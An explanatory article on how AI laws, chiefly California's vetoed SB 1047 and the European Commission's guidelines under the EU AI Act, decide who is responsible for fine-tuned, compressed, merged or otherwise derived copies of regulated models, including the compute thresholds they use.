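# Covered model derivatives: how AI laws treat fine-tuned models, copies and combined software built on a regulated model

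## Base models, modifications and the legal question they raise

A derivative of an artificial intelligence model is an exact copy of it, a changed version, or a copy combined with other software. The phrase "covered model derivative" comes from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill used it for derivatives that remained the responsibility of the company that trained the original model. Newer laws in the European Union, California and New York impose duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents on developers of powerful models, but many of the people who copy, alter and redistribute these models never developed one. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba have passed one billion downloads and form the base of roughly 40% of new derivatives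 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

The model that someone else copies, changes or builds on is the base model, and the company or person that trained it is the original developer. Anyone else who changes it is a modifier. (Engineers also use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has been through only the first stage of training.)

### Weights and training

The models that these laws regulate are neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A program sets the weights during training. It repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights and a few similar trained numbers are the model's parameters.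 Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*.

In practice, a finished model is a set of files. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture (how the units connect) can run the model on suitable hardware without the original developer's help. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions from laws, standards and academic papers and similarly defines a model as its trained parameters and their architecture.

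The first and most expensive stage of training is pre-training, in which the developer trains the network on a very large and varied collection of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model, usually on far less data. A developer might fine-tune a general model on a large set of radiological images, an example from the same report, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Developers also use this stage to train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

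Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as pre-training, by the same procedure. The weights never become fixed, so anyone who has the files can continue training the model after the original developer stops.

### What can be done to a finished model

The simplest derivative is an exact copy. It behaves identically to the original and differs only in who holds it and what they use it for.

Compression makes a copy of a model smaller, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to fit on a single data-centre chip. Quantisation changes almost every weight slightly, without any further training.

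In full fine-tuning, the modifier continues training the model on new data, and all of its weights can change. The aim may be to add a skill, a language or a house style, or to undo the original developer's safety training. Bengio and colleagues list this last aim among the ways malicious actors can alter a model whose weights they hold.

A cheaper variant leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of add-on weights, called an adapter. In the most common design, the modifier adds the product of two thin tables, *B* × *A*, to a large table of weights *W*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The modifier can publish the adapter alone as a small file, but it is useless without the base model. Anyone who has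 the base model can merge the adapter into it and save the result as a single ordinary set of weights.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture, often fine-tuned versions of one base model. The simplest method averages their corresponding weights. Merging requires no training, yet the merged model can keep abilities from each of the originals.

Distillation, by contrast, leaves the base model's files unchanged. The modifier collects the outputs of one model, the "teacher", and trains another, the "student", to reproduce them. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The method can spread a model's abilities even if nobody outside the company has ever had its weights. Because the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, it is hard to decide whether to treat it as a derivative at all.

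Lastly, a builder can leave the weights alone and add software around them, such as a chat window, a filter for harmful requests, a searchable database, or tools that let the model browse the web and run programs. The result is an AI system, a usable product with a model inside it. GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. Sun and colleagues count standing instructions and searchable databases as part of the system rather than the model, because neither consists of trained parameters. Added software can still greatly change what a model accomplishes. Bengio and colleagues use "scaffolding" to mean the tools and code that turn a model into an agent, which can plan and act over many steps with little supervision.

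These operations can be combined. One person may fine-tune a model, a second may merge the result with another fine-tuned version, a third may compress the merged model, and a company may then put the compressed model inside a customer-service product. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, who warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. A company at the end of such a chain may therefore not notice if the protections have weakened.

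### Open weights and access through an interface

Which of these things an outsider can do depends mostly on whether they have the model's weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, keep the weights on their own servers, and customers use the models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

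With open weights, anyone with enough skill and hardware can perform every operation described above, usually without the original developer knowing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward. Their framework, which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write, also acknowledges that developers can no longer trace what people do with the model. Websites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous version, and Bengio and colleagues think this does stop many casual users, but copies on private machines remain. The host of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it.

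Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models through an interface. The customer uploads training examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets access to a private version of the model. The company keeps the altered weights, and it can inspect the examples beforehand, refuse the job, monitor how the customer uses the model and switch it off. It is unclear which of the two modified the model, because the customer chose the training examples and the company ran the training. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), leaves the question to case-by-case assessment and suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor.

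Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent every kind of derivative. A paying customer can still build software around the model or train another model on its answers, unless the company notices and cuts off access.

### Counting operations

Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide when a model is powerful enough to regulate and when a modification is large enough to matter. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) The Commission chose training compute because it combines the size of the model and the quantity of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. In the same guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that it is "an imperfect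 proxy for generality and capabilities".

There are two standard ways to estimate it. The first counts the operations from the design of the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model processes text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the notes that the research group publishes with its database of models, explains the 6. To process one token, the network uses each weight for about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes about twice as many, or four more. If the developer runs the same data through the model several times, each pass counts toward *D*. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* is about 10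 trillion. In designs that activate only part of the network for each token, *P* covers only the active part.

The second method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran in seconds, *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* is the utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips reached. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large training runs.

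Under the first formula, pre-training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a modifier then fine-tunes all of its weights on 1 billion tokens, several thousand books' worth of text, that adds 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9, or about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. This is one fifteen-thousandth of the pre-training compute. The parameter count cancels out, so the ratio is just 1 billion tokens to 15 trillion.

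The hardware formula can also be used to convert a number of operations into chips and running time. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. At 40% utilisation, the pre-training run would occupy 10,000 of these chips for about 18 days, while the fine-tuning run would take a single server with eight of them about 37 hours. Training an adapter instead would save only roughly a third of the operations, despite its smaller size, because the data still has to pass forwards and backwards through the whole frozen model.

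Both formulas are approximations, and the Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. When a company discloses neither its chips nor its training time, Epoch AI labels its own estimate speculative, with 90% confidence that it is within a factor of about 31 of the true figure. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 has this label. A modifier who needs to know how much compute went into someone else's closed model may be unable to estimate it any more accurately.

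The formulas also don't specify which operations to count, and that is a legal choice. The Commission counts the compute that went into each set of weights in a merged model, but for a distilled model it leaves out all the compute that trained the teacher.

### Who answers for a derivative

A law that puts duties on "the developer" of a model is easy to apply when one company trains the model, holds it and sells access to it. Once other people make derivatives, legislators have to decide whether a derivative is still the same model, for which the original developer is responsible, or a new model with its own developer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain why neither the original developer nor the modifier is an obvious choice to bear the duties. Original developers cannot predict or guard against every modification. Modifiers often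 know too little about the base model to judge the risks of their changes. They are also numerous and scattered across the world, and many are very small.

A workable rule has to fall somewhere between treating every derivative as the original developer's model and treating every derivative as a new one. Under the first approach, a company that published its weights would be responsible for changes it never saw and could not reverse, so it might decide not to publish them. Under the second, a student who fine-tuned a model over a weekend would face the same paperwork as the company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing the original. A company could also try to escape its duties by having a friendly modifier make a trivial change to its model. The EU's AI Act as adopted did not draw a line between these extremes. Its preamble recognises that developers may fine-tune models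 "into new models", but the Commission observes that the Act sets no conditions for when the modifier becomes responsible. Bengio and colleagues report more generally that it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

Lawmakers and regulators have so far tried three tests, all based on compute, measured in FLOP. SB 1047 would have treated a derivative as a new model if its fine-tuning used more than a fixed amount of compute. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold as a share of the compute used to train the original model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run.

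## The fixed threshold in California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required the developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophes, to publish a safety plan and to hire outside auditors. Both houses of the Legislature passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Legislators rewrote its rules on derivatives several times between spring and August, and committee papers and sponsors' notes explain many of the changes.

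### Covered models and their derivatives

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The developer had to estimate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not claim a lower figure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), 10^26 operations was roughly ten times what any existing model had needed.

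A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone had changed after training by means other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a compute cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

Most of what people do to a finished model fits on the bill's list of derivatives. A model that someone downloads and runs without changes is an unmodified copy. Compression and merging use no new training data, so both would presumably have counted as changes other than fine-tuning. A chatbot or agent built around the model is a copy combined with other software. Adapters are harder to place because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data, and an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged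 until somebody merges it into them. Distillation falls outside the list because a student model is not a copy of its teacher. The bill would have covered a student only if the student's own training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

The original developer stayed responsible for every derivative on the list. The bill defined a developer as whoever performed the initial training of a covered model, so someone who copied, compressed or hosted the model, or built a product on it, had none of a developer's duties. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the bill's supporters circulated, the only others with obligations were operators of large computing clusters and, under a whistleblower protection rule, developers' contractors. A cloud company could therefore have offered an unmodified copy of a covered model to thousands of customers, and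 the company that trained the model would have remained responsible for its safeguards.

### When a fine-tune became a new model

SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned copy as a covered model in its own right if the modifier used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the compute cost more than $10 million at market prices. The bill made the modifier the copy's developer, with the same duties as a company that had trained a model from scratch.

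Very few people modifying a model would have come near the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/70,000 of the threshold. Fine-tuning a model with a hundred times as many parameters on the same data would still take only about 1/700 of it.

The fine-tuning threshold was fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations, so it was a different share of each base model's training compute. It was about 30% for a model trained with just over 10^26 operations and 3% for one trained with 10^27. As models grew, a modifier would have become a new developer after adding proportionally less training, unless regulators changed the threshold. The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to review both compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that.

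A fine-tune had to pass both limits to become a new model, and it could pass one without the other. The definitions sort fine-tuned copies as follows:

| Compute used for fine-tuning | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered model derivative; original developer responsible | Fits neither definition |
| More than 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model; modifier responsible | Fits neither definition |

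(A fine-tune of exactly 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million fits both definitions, because legislators wrote "equal to or greater than" in one and "not exceeding" in the other.)

The right-hand column contains almost every fine-tune. Read literally, the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative but not a copy that someone had retrained for $5,000. This was probably a drafting mistake. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), summarising the July text, described derivatives as including copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations and did not mention cost. In August Wiener added the $10 million limit to the definition of a new covered model, to spare small modifiers, and the same clause went into the definition of a derivative. There it removed small modifiers' work from the original developer's responsibility. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments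 Overview*, explained the change only as relief for people who fine-tune. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill.

A court could have closed the gap. The bill instructed judges to construe it liberally in line with its purposes, and a lightly fine-tuned copy arguably remained a covered model under the main definition because its training took more than 10^26 operations. The original developer's testing also had to address "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. A developer who ignored cheap fine-tunes would have taken a considerable legal risk.

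Pillsbury (2024), another law firm, listed fine-tuned covered models among the derivatives without giving the compute or cost limit, which would make the original developer responsible for even the largest fine-tune. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a briefing from an AI safety organisation, matches the bill in describing models fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 additional operations, at a cost of over $10 million, as new models.

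### What the $10 million limit added

At 2024 prices the dollar limit would almost never have changed the result. At 50% utilisation and the European Commission's peak speed for the H100, one chip performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 3,600 ≈ 1.78 × 10^18 operations per hour.

A fine-tune at the line therefore needs

(3 × 10^25) ÷ (1.78 × 10^18) ≈ 16.9 million chip-hours,

or 10,000 chips running for about 70 days. Dividing $10 million by 16.9 million chip-hours gives about $0.59 an hour. At any higher price, a modifier who reached 3 × 10^25 operations would already have spent more than $10 million, and the dollar limit would have made no difference.

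Market prices appear to have been well above the break-even price. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote to the Assembly committee that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. With the same chip and utilisation, that is 56 million chip-hours at $1.78 or more each, three times the break-even price. A fine-tune at the threshold would have cost about $30 million.

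The bill's own thresholds lead to a similar conclusion without any assumption about chips. Suppose that a developer trained a covered model with *B* operations. The compute must have cost more than $100 million, so each operation cost more than $10^8 ÷ *B*. If prices have not changed since, a fine-tune of 3 × 10^25 operations costs more than

(3 × 10^25) × (10^8 ÷ *B*) = $(3 × 10^33) ÷ *B*.

At the same price per operation as the original training, fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations would cost at least $10 million if the base model was trained with no more than 3 × 10^26 operations. The dollar limit could therefore have mattered only for larger base models, or if computing had become much cheaper between the original training and the fine-tuning.

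The fixed $10 million threshold was mainly meant to limit what regulators could do later. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation. At the price implied by Encode Justice's estimate, $10 million buys about 10^25 operations. If the agency had set the compute threshold below that, the dollar threshold would have become the effective limit. Calvin therefore called it a "permanent fine-tuning threshold" and promised that smaller runs would never create obligations under the bill.

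### What the original developer owed for derivatives

The bill attached some duties only to derivatives that the developer controlled and others to all derivatives, wherever they were.

Before training began, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a developer that had released its weights did not control the copies other people used, so it did not have to be able to shut them down. The developer also had to protect the derivatives it controlled against theft and unsafe modification, and to report safety incidents involving them to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

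The bill did not define "control." A company that sold fine-tuning of a closed model through an interface would presumably have controlled the resulting versions, because it kept the altered weights on its own servers. It is less clear who would have controlled a copy that a developer licensed to another company to run on that company's machines.

The developer's testing and safeguard duties extended to derivatives. Before training, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol with a procedure for evaluating whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The protocol had to describe how the tests dealt with the risks of later modification and the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model. Before using the model or making it available for anything other than training and evaluation, the developer had to take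 reasonable care to put in place safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure that a derivative's actions, and any resulting harm, could be traced to that derivative. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

SB 1047 did not limit the duty to build in safeguards to models that developers "directly control", although the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes their liability as limited to those models. This would have mattered most to developers of open-weight models, who could have ignored downloaded copies when planning for a shutdown but would have had to consider them when deciding whether to release the weights.

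The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included the same level of casualties or damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person doing the same thing would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

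The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from the model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do damage, and harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible. In their summary, the bill's supporters expected judges to ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, which lawyers call a "but-for" test.

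The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the market cost of the compute used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million, in addition to damages. The developer could not use its licence terms to shift this liability to anyone who modified the model, because the bill made such clauses void.

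A harmful derivative did not by itself make the developer liable. The attorney general still had to show that the developer had violated the bill, for example by failing to take reasonable care. Courts were to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A company that had tested its model against foreseeable fine-tuning before publishing the weights would have had a defence even if someone later modified the model and used it to cause serious harm.

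### From "nonderivative" models to a fixed line

Early drafts of the bill put most duties on the developers of covered models that were not derivatives. They defined a derivative as any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. Only models trained entirely independently were excluded. A company could therefore have spent $50 million retraining someone else's covered model, and the result would still have counted as a derivative.

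Under Wiener's amendment of 5 June 2024, a model no longer counted as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. The amendment also added the $100 million condition to the definition of a covered model and removed an alternative test that would have covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

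A modifier cannot apply a percentage threshold without knowing the size of the original training run. The June version therefore required developers who gave others access that allowed fine-tuning to also give them enough information to tell whether they had exceeded the threshold. Two weeks later the Assembly privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations and deleted the duty to inform. A modifier could then compare its own run with the number in the bill, without information from the original developer.

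The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found a loophole in the bill's treatment of unmodified copies. The bill exempted derivatives from most of its requirements, and its definition did not specify that someone other than the developer had to hold them. According to the committee, a developer could have trained a model, copied it unaltered onto different hardware and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee closed the loophole by introducing the term "covered model derivative" and making developers responsible for these derivatives as well as for covered models.

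The committee was much less confident about the new threshold. Its analysis cites a leaked and possibly unreliable account that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cites OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee converted to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the original training data. The bill held the original developer responsible for models fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original compute. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range. The comparison is rough, since changing how a model answers is much easier than teaching it a dangerous new skill, though removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also a change in how it answers. The committee kept the threshold and gave a state agency the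 power to revise it from 2027.

Wiener announced the last major changes on 15 August, and the Legislature added them to the bill over the following week. They included the $10 million limit and a rule for successive modifications. An open-weight model may already have gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning by the time someone downloads it. Calvin explained that a person would become a developer only if they did the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. If five companies in turn each added 10^25 operations to the same model, the total would be 5 × 10^25, but none of them would become its developer. Calvin expected the courts to stop people from splitting up a run to stay under the threshold, but the companies in this example need not have coordinated. California's later SB 53 instead counts successive modifications together.

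The August amendments also lowered the standard of conduct. Earlier drafts had required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that its models and their derivatives posed no unreasonable risk. The final bill required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. This partly addressed the committee's doubts, because a developer can hardly give assurances about modifications it cannot predict, but it can still take care over them.

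### Objections over open models

The bill's opponents included Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Meta had the most direct interest in the rules on derivatives because it had published the weights of its Llama models. The California Chamber of Commerce made the case for open models to the Assembly committee on behalf of a coalition of trade associations.

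The Chamber first objected to the shutdown requirement, arguing that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models, which would make the models harder to publish. The committee responded by rewriting the definition of full shutdown to let developers build the capability into the hardware that runs a model, and to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch", and the final text supports that assurance.

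The Chamber's other objection, which was harder to answer, was that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". It argued that liability should rest with the person who intends the harm. In August, the AI news site Maginative reported that critics shared this fear and thought liability for other people's modifications could make open models too risky to release.

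Wiener usually replied by pointing to the bill's spending thresholds. Fortune (2024) reported that he defended the bill as applying only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most smaller startups. This was a good answer to a startup that wanted to adapt an open model, but it did not help a company above the training threshold that wanted to publish its model's weights. For such a company, the sponsors relied on the reasonable care standard and the requirement that the model have materially enabled the harm.

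These protections were weakest for the most capable models. If a model gave criminals abilities they could not get elsewhere, its developer could not argue that the harm would have happened anyway. If the developer also knew that users could cheaply remove the model's safeguards, it would struggle to show that publishing the weights was reasonable. For such a model, the bill would in practice have prohibited an open release. Supporters could regard this as the purpose of the bill, since publication cannot be undone. Critics could reply that the developer had to make this judgement before release, without an agreed test for how much protection was enough, and faced a large penalty if it guessed wrong.

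The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, raised the opposite objection. It told the committee that the bill gave "special treatment" to the largest existing models and their derivatives, and that this would discourage newcomers from training their own models. The argument applied best to the early drafts, which exempted derivatives from most duties. The June amendments made original developers responsible for derivatives as well, but a startup would still have had fewer obligations building on someone else's covered model than training its own.

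Not every AI company was opposed. Fortune reported that Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of its suggested amendments.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also thought the bill too strict in some cases, since it applied demanding standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He did not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open models.

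Newsom accepted that California should act before a catastrophe, and that it might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he wanted rules based on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text.

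Newsom's two complaints are compatible, however, if the law should regulate systems by how people use them and not by how much they cost to train. Such a law would put more of the burden on whoever deploys a derivative, and who counted as the developer would matter less.

The governor's objection about small models had merit, and the bill's supporters had partly conceded it. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but it could not have extended the bill by regulation to models that cost less than $100 million to train. The Assembly committee had noted in June that the Legislature might have to change that figure if powerful models became cheaper. Wiener had relied on the $100 million limit to reassure startups, so he could not easily have given it up.

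Newsom's demand for evidence also applies to the rule on derivatives, although he did not raise it there. The committee that put the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations into the bill had compared it with the only figures it had on how much fine-tuning changes a model, and had found what it called a "clear disconnect". The Legislature passed the threshold anyway, planning to correct it later. The veto made that correction unnecessary, and Wiener left the fixed threshold out of SB 53, the successor bill that Newsom signed in 2025.

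## The one-third rule in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, while the California Legislature was still amending SB 1047. Part of the Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

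The Act contains very little about derivatives. The numbered recitals in its preamble guide courts in reading the law but create no duties. Recital 97 mentions fine-tuning models "into new models", but no article sets conditions for this. Recital 109 adds that someone who modifies a model should have duties only for the modification. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, says it is "not always clear" whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply after a modification.

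The European Commission, which alone enforces these duties, published guidelines on their scope on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. The July text was formally a draft. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) said the Commission was expected to adopt it after translating it into all EU languages. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers*, a summary from the University of Trento, dates the adoption to November 2025 and gives the same thresholds. As of May 2026, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no revised version.

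### A significant change

The Commission starts from the position that most modifications should not create a new provider. It relies on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type". By analogy, a modifier becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most advanced models.)

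Such a change is hard to measure, so the Commission adds a number. A modifier should normally count as a provider if

*C*(modification) > ⅓ × *C*(original model),

where *C* is training compute. The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion" and insists on assessing each case individually. In theory, therefore, a smaller modification could still make someone a provider if it changed the model enough. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission is more categorical: modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that read only the FAQ would think that it was safe below the line, which the guidelines do not promise.

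The Commission bases the one-third threshold on an expectation that this much additional training will change a model significantly. It cites no experiments, but it does connect the threshold to the purpose of each duty. Regulators and companies that build on the model need to know about its new properties. A modification of this size probably also used a lot of data, which may raise copyright questions. The Commission also doubts that the provider of an original model with systemic risk could have foreseen the effect of so much additional training when assessing its risks.

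The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The number of parameters cancels out when the two amounts are compared, which leaves only the numbers of training tokens, *D*:

*D*(modification) > ⅓ × *D*(original).

In ordinary training, a modifier becomes a provider by using more than a third as much data as the original developer. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion, whether the model has 7 billion parameters or 700 billion. The Commission says it aims to treat models equally regardless of size and to avoid discouraging people from modifying small ones.

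SB 1047's fixed threshold would have become proportionally stricter as models grew, while the EU's has the opposite weakness of permitting more additional training on larger models. Someone could use up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP to modify a 10^27 FLOP model without exceeding the EU threshold. That is more than three times the compute SB 1047 required for a covered model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed a third and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

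### Who counts as a modifier

The one-third rule applies only to a "downstream actor", someone other than the original provider who is not working on the provider's behalf. The Commission treats the original provider's own later versions as the same model. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before and after release. A company that compresses its model or fine-tunes it again therefore doesn't have a new model, however much compute it uses, although another large pre-training run would presumably start a new lifecycle. The company must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle. It must also track the model's total training compute and notify the Commission if later training takes the total past 10^25 FLOP,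 the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

The same additional training can have different legal results depending on who does it, because the rule is there to identify who is responsible for the changed model. When the original provider makes the change, the responsible party is already known.

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an interface, the Commission's footnote about control over the weights supports treating the company that runs the service as the modifier. If that company is also the original provider, the customer's private version is part of the provider's own model and the one-third rule does not apply, but it does apply if the customer counts as the modifier. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later FAQ from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models,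 bases the answer on the level of modification and on who has operational control of the result.

A website does not become a provider by hosting a model. In one of the Commission's examples, actor A develops a model and uploads it to actor C's repository, and A is the provider. Someone who reposts an unchanged copy has not developed a model either, and the Act defines placing on the market as making a model available in the EU for the first time.

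In one situation, a company can become the provider of a model without changing its weights. If a developer outside the EU clearly and unequivocally forbids distribution and use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there anyway, the Commission treats the seller as the model's provider. Recital 109, which limits a company's duties to the modification it made, would not help the seller, because it has not modified the model.

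### Which operations count

The Commission uses two measures of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has it, the Commission uses "cumulative" compute, which in principle covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. (Readers who look up these definitions should know that the July text's cross-references are often three paragraphs out. It refers to paragraph 115 for the meaning of training compute, which is in paragraph 118.)

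The main difference is in synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by a model. Under the cumulative measure, a developer must include the compute spent generating data that is not publicly accessible, even if it discarded the data. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

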